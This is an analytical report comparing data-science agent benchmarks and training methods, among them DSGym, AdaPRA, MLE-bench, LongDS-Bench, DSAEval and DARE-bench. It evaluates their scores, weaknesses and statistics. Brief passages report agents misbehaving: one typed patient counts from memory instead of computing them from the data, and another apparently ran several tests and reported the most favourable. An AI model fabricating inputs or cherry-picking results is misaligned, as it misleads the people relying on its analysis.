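| Setup | Easy percentile | Easy above median | Hard percentile | Hard valid | Hard above median | Hard medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGym's harness, files reset | 44.5 | 50.0 | 21.3 | 68.5 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
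| New harness, files kept | 60.8 | 71.1 | 25.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| AdaPRA (new harness and reviewer) | 69.0 | 86.8 | 36.1 | 90.7 | 33.3 | 5.6 |
| AdaPRA with a fixed list of criteria | 67.3 | 86.8 | 31.8 | 88.9 | 22.2 | 5.6 |
| AdaPRA without running code | 63.0 | 86.8 | 31.8 | 90.7 | 25.9 | 9.3 |

The new harness raised the Easy percentile by 16.3 points and the Hard percentile by 4.2. It gave the agent different tools as well as a workspace that kept files between attempts, so the workspace may not explain all of the gains. A separate test suggests that the tools matter a lot. With only one attempt at each Easy competition, and so no earlier work to reuse, the agent reached a percentile of 48.4 in the new harness, higher than the best of five attempts in DSGym's. Only 41.0 percent of this model's Easy attempts in DSGym's harness were valid, so it may simply have handled the format badly.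 A fair test of the workspace would keep the new tools and delete the files between attempts.

The reviewer's effect is easier to isolate because the harness stays the same. The reviewer added 8.2 points on Easy and 10.6 on Hard, both too large to attribute to chance. The Hard result is more convincing because the reviewer's criteria came from the Easy competitions. The agent beat the median in 18 of the 54 Hard competitions with the reviewer and in 10 without it, but won three medals either way.

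Some of this improvement may reflect advice from a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't do the competitions itself in any of the main setups, so the study doesn't show whether supervising a weaker agent is better than replacing it. The agent did slightly worse with reviews from DataPRM, a small model that judges one step at a time, than with no reviews. The reviewer also accounts for 75 percent of the cost of a Hard run.

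The reviews support the idea of simplicity bias with much more data than two case studies. The most common failures on both splits were trying too few types of model and repeating almost identical experiments. These failures occurred in 68 to 84 percent of attempts, depending on the criterion and the split. The agent improved when the reviewer pointed them out, which suggests that it was already capable of better work.

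Naik and colleagues report that AdaPRA matches or exceeds GPT-5.1 at its high setting. On Easy, their single-attempt averages are about equal, at 61.0 and 60.4. On Hard, AdaPRA beats the median in 33.3 percent of competitions, but this figure uses the best of five attempts, chosen using Kaggle's scores. GPT-5.1's 14.3 percent comes from one attempt and probably covers only 42 competitions. The single-attempt averages for Hard also seem to leave out competitions without any valid attempt, because the average percentile for DSGym's harness is 25.2, higher than the 21.3 for its best attempts, which would be impossible if both covered the same competitions.

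### MLE-bench scores in late 2026

Agents have improved greatly on MLE-bench since 2024. The table gives the share of its 75 competitions in which each system won a medal. The systems used different hardware, so small differences in their scores mean little.

| System | Date | Hours per competition | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with AIDE | October 2024 | 24 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 with R&D-Agent | September 2025 | 12 | 35.1 |
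| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 24 | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 48 | 76.0 |
| Humanize MLE Agents | October 2026 | 6 | 78.2 |

In the highest-scoring system, from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take turns working on the same files. Each model runs at most five experiments before handing over to the other, which starts with an empty conversation. Under the same six-hour limit, the best single model in the study won medals in 72.4 percent of competitions. The researchers also found that after three hours, models working alone wrote responses 30 to 45 percent shorter than in the first two hours, and their scores rose more slowly. Response length is only a rough indication of effort, but the pattern resembles the early stopping in DSGym.

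Pro² Agent studies the problem before writing a solution. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) have it list what might limit performance, search for possible remedies and test them one at a time. A stronger model supervises it every 10 steps, as often as AdaPRA's reviewer does on Easy. In the 22 competitions of MLEBench-Lite, its first complete solution won a medal 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for the same models and tools without this preparation. Part of the gain may come from its web searches, which Nie and colleagues did not allow in their tests.

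DSGym includes the 22 competitions in MLEBench-Lite, so results on the two can be compared directly. The best models in the DSGym paper won 5 medals in these competitions. The two-model system of Li and colleagues won 19 with GPT-5.6 Sol going first. The published DSPredict scores are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do. AdaPRA's results don't show this either, because they are for an 80-billion-parameter open model.

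Elaborate harnesses may become less useful as models improve. On 16 MLE-bench competitions, Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek's own simple harness with ScienceFlow, a specialised harness that had four times as much time. ScienceFlow raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 16.7 to 25.0 percent but lowered the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 77.1 to 68.8 percent. AdaPRA's gains with Qwen3-Coder-Next might also be smaller with a stronger agent.

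Leaks inflate some high MLE-bench scores. The February 2026 entry that led OpenAI's leaderboard with 77.78 percent is marked to show that its makers acknowledged using leaked test answers. OpenAI lists several competitions whose files reveal the answers. In one, agents predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit succeeded, but a column naming the giver shows the outcome. OpenAI recommends dropping that competition, which is one of the 22 in MLEBench-Lite and therefore part of DSGym.

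## Choosing other tests for work that DSGym does not cover

To keep scoring reproducible, Nie and colleagues left out charts, open-ended exploration, results that vary by chance, and questions with several defensible answers. The analysis questions they wrote themselves cover only one specialist science, bioinformatics.

Several tests from 2026 cover parts of this missing work, and some include settings that DSGym's tasks lack, such as linked databases and a full desktop. The models in these studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

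### Questions that span several databases

A DSGym agent finds its data in a folder of files, but companies often keep related facts in separate databases that don't match. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies that were building data agents and based the Data Agent Benchmark on the problems those companies described. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets in four database systems, and every question needs at least two databases. In 73 percent of the questions, the same identifier appears in different forms across databases. In 84 percent, the agent has to extract facts from free text.

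One question is which English-language books of literature and fiction have a perfect average rating. A PostgreSQL database describes the books, and an SQLite database holds the reviews. The researchers deleted the column for each book's language and moved the language into a sentence in a general "details" column, so the agent has to find it there. It must then recognise that bid_123 in one database and bref_123 in the other refer to the same book, match the reviews to the books and average the ratings.

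For each question, a Python script checks whether the response contains the correct answer. The script doesn't check for wrong information, so an agent that listed every book in the category would pass. Ma and colleagues accepted this weakness because catching wrong information would require human reviewers or a language-model judge.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 57 percent on a single try, compared with 52 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With five tries per question, the best agent answered 70 percent of the questions correctly at least once, but a user who got different answers would still have to choose one. No agent ever answered any of the three questions about patents.

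These averages give each dataset equal weight, so the three patent questions count as much as 13 questions about customer records. If every question counted equally, GPT-5.5 would score about 55 percent, Claude about 50 and Gemini about 48, which would put Claude ahead of Gemini. The three models also ran in different scaffolds, so the order of the lower two is weak evidence of which model is better.

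Agents usually found the right tables and then made mistakes in the calculation. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 57 percent to faulty code, 31 percent to a bad plan and 11 percent to the wrong data. These shares are rough, since a human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on only 20 of 30 attempts. Many of the coding errors came from regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. One agent's program recorded women as men because its pattern for "MALE" also matched part of "FEMALE". Telling the agents how the researchers had altered the data barely helped. Without these hints, Gemini's score fell by 4 points, while the other two models did slightly better.

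### Long analyses that change direction

DSGym's questions are independent of one another, whereas analysts often build on earlier results, revise an assumption and later return to the old one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with 68 tasks based on public Kaggle notebooks. The tasks average about 33 successive requests each, 2,225 in total. The agents ran in DSGym's software, which can therefore handle long sessions even though DSGym's published tasks don't need them.

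In one task, the agent assesses possible markets for Netflix over 36 requests. At request 18, it has to change the cutoff for what counts as a long film, but only for that answer. At request 24, it has to combine the top markets from request 23 with the scores from request 12, from before a penalty for director concentration was added. An agent that doesn't restore the old cutoff, or uses the latest scores, will produce plausible but wrong numbers without an error message.

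Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 48.45 percent. Across the five models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. This doesn't mean that the agents simply forgot more as they went on, because one early error can spoil many later answers. The average request depends directly on about three earlier ones. Suppose that an agent handles 90 percent of requests correctly when it has the right inputs. If a request needs three earlier results that don't depend on one another, the chance that all four steps are correct is

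0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

and it falls further if the earlier results have inputs of their own. Errors inherited from earlier requests were in fact the largest category in the researchers' failure analysis.

Xu and colleagues also cleared GPT-5.4's variables and intermediate results once during a task while keeping the conversation. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and fell substantially where it had been doing well. They suggest that a reset can help an agent recover from corrupted results. But they grouped the tasks by accuracy on the same requests they used for the comparison. Some tasks in the low group had probably gone badly by chance and would have improved on any second run, so the small gain is weak evidence for resets.

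Models score close to zero on LongDS-Bench when they don't have the data files, the same kind of check that exposed problems in QRData. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.72 percent without the files and 43.50 percent with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 1.24 percent without them and 31.97 percent with them. An answer may be a ranked list with a score for every entry, which is almost impossible to guess. The low scores without the files mean that memorised answers can't explain much of the models' performance, although the models may still have learned useful methods from the public notebooks.

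Nineteen of the 68 tasks concern geoscience, one of the fields that Nie and colleagues left for future work. They come from notebooks on subjects such as drinking water, energy use and earthquakes, and probably require general statistics more than specialist methods. A laboratory that wants an agent to process raw seismic records would still have to write its own test questions.

### Work across desktop programs

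DSGym's scaffold runs the agent's code, but on an ordinary computer someone has to open an editor, save the code and run it in a terminal. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this on an Ubuntu desktop with VS Code, Jupyter, a terminal and Chrome. The agent sees a screenshot and, in some trials, a text description of the windows and buttons. It responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes, up to 15 actions per task.

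The test has 275 tasks. In one, the agent combines battery power, talk time and weight into a new measure of phone efficiency, draws a bar chart of the averages for different groups and names the best group. After each task, a program checks the files the agent left on the computer, for example to see whether a correlation is within 0.01 of the expected value or a chart has the right labels and data. In about 10 percent of tasks, a language model also judges the chart's appearance.

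Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.70 percent of the tasks, GPT-5 completed 29.81 percent, and three human participants completed 85.09 percent overall. No open-source agent completed more than about 1 percent. Nearly all of the open-source agents' failures came from misreading or mishandling the screen, so their skill at analysis made little difference.

DSAgentBench scores depend heavily on how well a model operates the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 9.21 percent of the DSAgentBench tasks, but it had the highest score on the hard DABStep questions in DSGym, where it could run code directly. A team whose agents don't operate a desktop can ignore a low DSAgentBench score.

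The limit of 15 actions seems tight for work that often takes several stages. Raising it to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.54 to 25.81 percent. That trial probably used GPT-4o, whose score matches the lower figure, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra actions. The test is also less varied than a desktop environment allows, since 95.3 percent of it concerns tables and only 10.2 percent of tasks use the browser.

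### Charts and open-ended problems

*DSAEval* (2026), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, comes closest to covering the charts and open-ended problems that DSGym excludes. It has 641 problems based on 285 datasets, which include images and text as well as tables. Agents can look at the charts they draw and must finish with a written report. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the work from 0 to 10. Reasoning and code each count for 30 percent of the score, and the final result counts for 40 percent.

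Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of the 13 models, at 8.164. The researchers also tested three other models with and without the ability to see charts. Seeing charts raised their scores in all 12 comparisons, by 2.04 to 11.30 percent. GPT-5-nano's score on exploratory analysis, for instance, rose from 7.08 to 7.43. Some gains were small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in every comparison suggests that DSGym's text-only output holds agents back a little.

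The main advantage of a language-model judge is that it can accept a good solution that differs from the reference. In one DSAEval problem, the agent has to clean social media posts and measure their sentiment with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. The reference solution measured the cleaned text, in which "amazing" had become "amaz". VADER rated a post about an amazing workout as neutral, apparently because it didn't recognise the shortened word. An agent measured the original posts instead and got 0.8221 for one about a beautiful day, where the reference answer was 0.4939. Exact matching would count this as an error, although the agent's method was arguably better and the question was unclear about which text to use.

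This flexibility makes the scores harder to interpret. DSAEval's judges are told to give a final result 5 or 6 points if it is correct and as good as the reference, and to keep top marks for something better, such as charts good enough to publish. A model can therefore earn points for polish, and a score of 8.164 doesn't mean that 82 percent of its answers were correct.

Judges may also have biases. The two judges' scores for the same piece of work differed by one point on average, more than the 0.86-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaging over 641 problems removes much of the random disagreement, and the judges ranked the models in a similar order. But averaging wouldn't remove a shared preference for long reports, or a judge's preference for models from its own developer. The judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took first and third place. Three doctoral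 students checked the judges' scores and mostly agreed with them, but they rated only Gemini 3 Pro's work, so their check can't rule out favouritism towards the Claude and GPT models.

Judging is easier when a model only has to compare an answer with a fixed reference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does this in LongDS-Bench, and Xu and colleagues found that it agreed with human reviewers on 93.11 percent of 450 answers. It passed 22 answers that the reviewers considered wrong and failed 9 that they considered right. If the same error rates apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its true accuracy is about 46 percent instead of the reported 48.45. That error seems acceptable for a test that lets agents answer in any format, but the finding doesn't justify the same trust in a model that rates the quality of a whole report.

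### Checking whether an agent can tell signal from noise

All of these tests grade the work an agent has produced. But an agent can reach the right conclusion by luck, or reach the same conclusion whatever the data contain. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks for this. Both require a yes-or-no question, which the agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

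The researchers ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled separately. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns, so a school with small classes may end up with another school's test results. Any relationship the agent then reports comes from chance or a mistake in its analysis.

In both sets of runs, they also made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst's conclusion. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped names between columns, or told the agent that the answer was probably yes or probably no. Swapping names is the least harmless of these changes because the names no longer match the data. But the type of change explained less than 6 percent of the variation in answers for every dataset, so most of the variation was between runs with the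 same type of change.

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares the answers on real and shuffled data. If *f* and *g* are the smoothed distributions of the two sets of answers, their overlap is

∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

over the scale from 0 to 100. It is 0 if the two sets of answers are completely separate and 1 if they have the same distribution. Rewolinski and colleagues require an overlap below 0.2, though users can choose another threshold.

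One of their questions is whether schools with fewer students per teacher have better academic results. On the real data, the answers averaged 55.81 with a standard deviation of 19.89. The standard error over 100 runs is 19.89/√100, or about 2. The average is almost three standard errors above 50, so the agent passes the Yes check. But the overlap is 0.280, so the agent fails the Overlap check.

A question about whether gender affects mortgage approval had a slightly lower average, 53.46, but an overlap of only 0.102, so it passed both checks. Someone who looked only at the averages would have trusted the school result slightly more.

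Rewolinski and colleagues interpret the school result as a positive conclusion that may not be grounded in the data. The agent does seem to respond to the data, but its conclusion depends heavily on which run the user sees. Its answers on shuffled data averaged only 17.26, so it usually recognised noise. The overlap arose because its answers on the real data varied so widely that some were as negative as those on noise.

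If the reference answer were yes and the agent answered 75 on its only attempt, a test like DSGym would count the answer as correct, and the score wouldn't show that another run could have ended in a confident no. In the study, at least one run on each of the 11 datasets supported a yes, but only five datasets passed both checks. Five others failed both, but the agent wasn't necessarily wrong about them, because the right answer to some of those questions may be no.

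Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the results of the other runs was only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. When the original agent found a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

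The checks can't show that a stable conclusion is true, because an agent that leaves out the same important variable every time could pass both. They can also take many runs, particularly for the cases that need them most. Five to ten runs were enough to classify eight of the datasets reliably, but the school question needed more than 50 and the mortgage question about 100.

### Matching the test to the work

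For predictive modelling, MLE-bench is the main alternative to DSGym's Kaggle tasks, while DARE-bench and MLE-Dojo also provide tasks for training agents. The table covers the other kinds of work.

| Work to judge | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions across several databases | Data Agent Benchmark | accepts correct answers that come with false ones |
| Long analyses with changing assumptions | LongDS-Bench | one early error can spoil many later answers |
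| Work in desktop programs | DSAgentBench | mixes skill at analysis with skill at operating a screen |
| Charts and open-ended reports | DSAEval | people checked the judges on only one model's work |
| Reliability of a yes-or-no conclusion | Yes and Overlap checks | many runs per question, and consistent errors can pass |

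## Producing training examples and fine-tuning a small model

Nie and colleagues produced DSGym's training examples by having agents write new questions about the data files and solve them, with no human involvement. QRData and DABStep have only a few hundred questions each, and a model trained on the test questions could memorise the answers.

### From a seed question to a training example

The procedure starts with an existing question, called the seed. An agent in DSGym's default scaffold receives the seed, its background information and its data files, but not its answer. The agent explores the files and proposes a different question that someone could answer by running code. It must also supply a reference answer and an exact answer format, so it has to answer its own question.

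An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the seed asks how many card schemes appear in a table of payment fees, and that the table has four rules:

| Rule | Account type | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | yes |
| 2 | H | yes |
| 3 | (empty) | yes |
| 4 | R | (empty) |

As in DABStep, an empty field means the rule applies to every value. After reading the documentation, the agent asks how many rules apply when a merchant with account type R takes a credit card payment. Its code finds rules 1, 3 and 4, so the agent gives the count, 3, as the reference answer and specifies a whole number as the format.

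Next, agents attempt the new question several times, each time in a fresh environment and at temperature 0.8. If a model gives a possible next fragment of text the probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 0.8 would change the probabilities of two fragments from 70 and 30 percent to about 74 and 26 percent. The less likely fragment still appears fairly often, so the attempts differ in their code and sometimes in their answers. For example, three of four attempts at the fee question might produce the answer 3, and the fourth might produce 1.

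A language model then judges each attempt together with its question. Nie and colleagues gave it six criteria.

| Criterion | What the judge checks | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Query clarity and feasibility | the question is unambiguous and solvable | the documentation defines when a rule applies |
| Educational value | the question is complex enough to teach something | the agent needs a convention as well as a filter |
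| Exploratory competence | the agent explored the data sufficiently | it looked at the columns and the documentation |
| Execution robustness | the code ran, or the agent fixed its errors | a misspelled column name is fine if corrected |
| Task alignment | the code addresses this particular question | a count of debit card rules would fail |
| Answer plausibility | the output supports the answer, which agrees with the reference | 3 passes and 1 fails |

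The exploration criterion should exclude attempts like the one on the acupuncture question, where the agent typed in patient counts from memory. The execution criterion allows errors in a trajectory as long as the agent recovers from them, so the training data also includes examples of debugging.

Finally, a filter measures how similar each new question is in meaning to its seed and drops those that only reword it. It would drop "How many different card schemes does the fee table list?", for example. As Nie and colleagues describe it, the filter compares each new question only with its seed, so two nearly identical new questions could both remain.

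The researchers generated 3,700 candidate questions from a subset of QRData and DABStep, and kept 2,000 pairs of a question and a trajectory. They call this dataset DSGym-SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). At most about 54 percent of the candidate questions survived, and fewer did if some questions appear in several pairs.

The selection probably favours questions that were easier for the agents, because it drops any question for which no attempt matches the reference answer. The educational-value criterion works against this by removing trivial questions. Nie and colleagues don't report training a model on the unfiltered examples, so the benefit of the filtering is unknown.

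All of DABStep's questions use the same payment files, so training examples generated from DABStep seeds rely on the same files as the test questions. A model could learn conventions from these examples, such as the meaning of an empty field, without seeing any test questions.

Developers can also apply the sampling and judging steps to questions they already have. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* describes a similar procedure for machine-learning research. An automated system invents and debugs tasks based on real datasets, GPT-5 solves them, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters train on the recorded solutions.

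### What "execution-verified" means

Nie and colleagues describe their examples as execution-verified. This means that the agent that wrote the question got its answer by running code, the code in the recorded attempt also ran, and the judge considered the two answers consistent, though these checks don't guarantee that the answer is right.

In the fee example, the agent that writes the question could overlook the convention about empty fields. The first calculation below makes this mistake, while the second handles empty fields correctly:

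```python
simple = (fees["account_type"] == "R") & (fees["credit"] == "yes")
print(simple.sum())                      # 1

account = fees["account_type"].isna() | (fees["account_type"] == "R")
card = fees["credit"].isna() | (fees["credit"] == "yes")
print((account & card).sum())            # 3
```

Both run without an error. If the question's author used the first version, the reference answer would be 1. A later attempt with the same mistake would match that answer and be used for training, while a correct attempt would be discarded.

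How often this happens depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose that the same model writes and solves the question, that it gets the right answer with probability *q*, and that it makes one particular mistake with probability *w*. If its other mistakes rarely coincide, the share of wrong answers among the attempts that agree with the reference is

*w*² / (*q*² + *w*²)

| Right answer (*q*) | Common mistake (*w*) | Wrong references before the check | Wrong answers after it |
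|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 74% |

Agreement is a good check when the right answer is much more common than any single mistake, but it does harm when a mistake is more common, as can happen when a convention is easy to miss. No model in the DSGym paper answered more than 37 percent of the hard DABStep questions correctly, although the agents may have written easier questions for themselves.

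The judge might notice the missing convention, but there is evidence that language models often overlook this kind of mistake. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) call it a silent error, meaning that the code runs but its result is wrong. In one example, an agent tried to map a zone of deforestation risk around proposed roads. The program reported that it had saved the map, but the zone was missing. An existing reward model, which scores another model's work, marked the step as correct.

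Qiu and colleagues found that a model chose better solutions to DABStep questions when it could run its own code to check them, and better still when it could do so over several turns. Nie and colleagues describe a judge that assesses the recorded attempt, but don't mention it running any further code. A judge that recomputed the answer from the files would catch some additional mistakes, though it could still misunderstand the fee table in the same way as the author.

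### Training on the examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the beginning of a trajectory and learns to predict what the agent wrote next. If the agent's text consists of fragments *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | everything before *y*ₜ)

The sum falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the fragments in the example. Trainers normally exclude the program's output from the sum because an agent should read that output, not learn to make it up.

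Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning program, and these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Warm-up | first 10 percent of training |
| Later learning rate | falls along a cosine curve |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 6 |
| Batch size | 8 |
| Gradient accumulation steps | 16 |
| NEFTune noise level | 10 |

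The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. It starts low, reaches its maximum after the warm-up and then declines. With gradient accumulation, the program processes 16 batches before each update. If the batch size of 8 is the total across all graphics processors, each update uses 128 examples, and six passes through 2,000 examples give about 94 updates. But LlamaFactory's batch size normally applies to each processor, so the same settings on eight processors would give only about 12 updates. A team that wants to repeat the training therefore needs to know how many processors the researchers used.

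NEFTune adds small random numbers to the vectors that represent the training text, which makes the model less likely to memorise the exact wording of its examples. This is a sensible precaution when a model trains on the same 2,000 examples six times.

After training, the model scored higher on every set of analysis questions. It also took more turns per attempt, and the length of each turn moved closer to that of two teacher models that Nie and colleagues used for comparison. They suggest that breaking the work into smaller steps helped with complex questions. That is plausible, but the model also learned about the data and the answer format, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

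### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A model that learns by imitation is trained on a successful agent's actions and gets no feedback on its own. It may therefore perform poorly after making a mistake that wasn't in its examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely.

A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. Its advantage is

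*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage, lowers it in attempts with a negative one, and limits how much one update can change it. If three of four attempts at the fee question earn a reward of 1 and the fourth earns 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.58, and the failed one has an advantage of −1.73.

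If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This would happen often with a weak model and hard questions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 2.9 percent of the hard DABStep questions correctly before fine-tuning. If it had that chance on every attempt at every question, all four attempts would fail about 89 percent of the time. Imitation avoids this problem because the model can learn from the teacher's correct solutions to questions the model would never have solved itself.

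Nie and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work, although DSGym can run the hundreds of parallel attempts it requires. They say rewards are hard to design when an agent gets only one result at the end of a long attempt. A wrong answer doesn't show which of 15 steps caused it. They also think the existing trajectories are too few, vary too much in quality and cover too little specialist science. Other groups have since worked on these problems.

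### DARE-bench and answers from recorded data

*DARE-bench* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of training tasks with 6,300 tasks built from tabular datasets on Kaggle. It reserves about 5 percent, those with the most recent updates, for testing. A language model helps choose a column to predict and writes the task description, but the correct answers come from the data or from running a reference program, not from an agent's agreement with its own earlier answer.

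Some tasks prescribe the whole procedure, including the random seed (the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable). An agent that follows the instructions should produce exactly the same predictions as the reference program, and it gets credit only if it does. In one failed attempt, the agent trained a suitable model but left out the seed, so its predictions differed. To make these tasks more realistic, the researchers corrupted about a fifth of the training data with impossible numbers or unexpected categories.

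In the other tasks, the agent can use any method, and the score depends on how close its predictions are to the hidden values. Numerical predictions are scored by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, and the researchers count negative values as 0. An agent can therefore earn partial credit, which gives reinforcement learning more information than a right-or-wrong score.

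Shu and colleagues first used imitation to train Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size of DSGym's. They sampled attempts and fine-tuned the model on those that met the scoring threshold. Its total score rose from 23.25 to between 41.12 and 42.91, depending on which of these attempts they used. Using all of them worked best by a small margin.

The mix of tasks mattered much more, as shown by these scores for Qwen3-32B on classification tasks (predicting a category) and regression tasks (predicting a number).

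| Training examples | Classification, fixed procedure | Classification, free choice | Regression, fixed procedure | Regression, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.1 | 30.7 | 15.2 | 35.9 |
| fixed procedure only | 41.0 | 22.4 | 47.8 | 27.9 |
| free choice only | 11.7 | 45.7 | 18.8 | 45.4 |
| both | 38.6 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 51.0 |

Training only on fixed procedures made the model worse at choosing its own. DSGym-SFT contains only analysis questions, so training on it could similarly make a model worse at predictive modelling.

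For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the division had made training unstable. Qwen3-4B's total score rose from 4.39 to 37.40. The plain average of its scores on the six task types, which is different from the total, rose from 3.3 to 30.3. The reinforcement learning and imitation experiments used models of different sizes, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning works better than imitation.

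Most of the improvement came from finishing more of the tasks. After training, the number of attempts by the small model that hit an execution limit fell from 661 to 331, and failures from faulty code fell from 174 to 91. Among the free-choice attempts that produced valid predictions, average quality rose only from 54.18 to 62.55. This comparison may understate the improvement in modelling, since the trained model probably completed some harder tasks that the original would have failed.

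The gains carried over to DSBench, an earlier test of data science agents, where the small model's score on modelling tasks rose from 18.23 to 40.00. The researchers had converted those tasks into DARE-bench's format, so practice with the format may account for part of the rise.

An agent's working style can also suit one test and not another. Shu and colleagues allowed five turns per task in their main comparison of models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did far worse than its predecessor because it divided the work into very small steps and ran out of turns. DSGym's fine-tuning encouraged the 4B model to take more turns, which would hurt it under such a limit.

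### Rewards for individual steps

Qiu and colleagues give credit within an attempt as well as at the end. Their model DataPRM, which has 4 billion parameters, reads each step, can run code to check it, and gives it one of three rewards:

- 1 for a sound step
- 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct, such as a wrong column name
- 0 for a mistake that leads the attempt to a dead end.

The middle value matters because data analysis involves some trial and error. An agent that guesses a column name wrong gets an error message and can then look up the right one. The researchers found that existing reward models often scored such a step as badly as a serious mistake, even in attempts that ended with the right answer.

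To train an agent, they combine the reward for the final answer with the average reward for the steps, giving each half the weight. Suppose two attempts at the fee question are both wrong. One reads the documentation, opens the right table and fails only at the final count, so its step rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The other goes wrong from the start and gets 0, 0 and 0. If only the answer were rewarded, both would receive 0, and the model would learn nothing from a group of such attempts. With step rewards, the first receives 0.33 and the second 0, so training can favour the better start.

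Qiu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The trained agent scored 78.73 percent on DABench, the source of DSGym's DAEval questions, and 64.84 percent on TableBench, a test of questions about tables. It beat both an agent trained by imitation and one rewarded only for its answers. The agent rewarded only for answers stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its attempts became more alike. With step rewards, the attempts stayed more varied and the average reward kept rising.

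DataPRM can also help without further training of the agent. Given 16 attempts by Qwen3 235B at each of the 450 DABStep questions, it chose a correct answer for 40.89 percent of them. Taking the most common answer gave 38.00 percent, a difference of 13 questions. The improvement takes a lot of computation, since DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens to check a sample.

The step rewards are only estimates. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the steps that DataPRM learned from, and its labels matched human judgments in 86 of 100 spot checks. Qiu and colleagues also left out tasks that involve training and applying predictive models, which may be why DataPRM's reviews didn't help the Kaggle agent in the AdaPRA study.

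### Training on Kaggle without running every model

Reinforcement learning is especially slow on Kaggle competitions because an agent may have to train a predictive model before it learns whether an idea worked. Rushi Qiang and colleagues released MLE-Dojo in 2025 as an interactive environment for this kind of training. An agent writes code, gets feedback from running it and receives a score based on the human leaderboard, but running the code still takes time and computation.

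In *DSWorld*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) try to avoid most of the time spent running code by predicting its results. A small program called the router estimates whether a piece of code will run quickly. If so, DSWorld runs it. If not, or if the run takes too long, a language model with 8 billion parameters predicts the output, including any error message or performance score. The researchers trained this model on about 8,000 examples of code and its results.

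They then trained Qwen3-8B agents on 105 MLE-Dojo tasks and tested them on 21 competitions from MLEBench-Lite, with three runs each. The counts in this table are the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

| Source of results during training | Runs with a medal, out of 63 | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 4.76 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 as simulator | 1 | 1.59 |
| DSWorld | 6 | 9.52 |
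| Real execution | 7 | 11.11 |

DSWorld came within one medal of real execution, but the numbers are too small to show that the two are equally good. The difference between no training and real execution is only four medals. Training lasted 10 steps, and a longer run might show a clearer effect of either method.

Yang and colleagues report that DSWorld made training about 14 times faster than real execution. Training with DSWorld took 277 minutes, and their table lists 3,854 minutes with the DeepSeek simulator and 335 with real execution. The claimed speed-up fits only if those last two times are swapped. If the table is correct as printed, DSWorld was only about 1.2 times faster than real execution.

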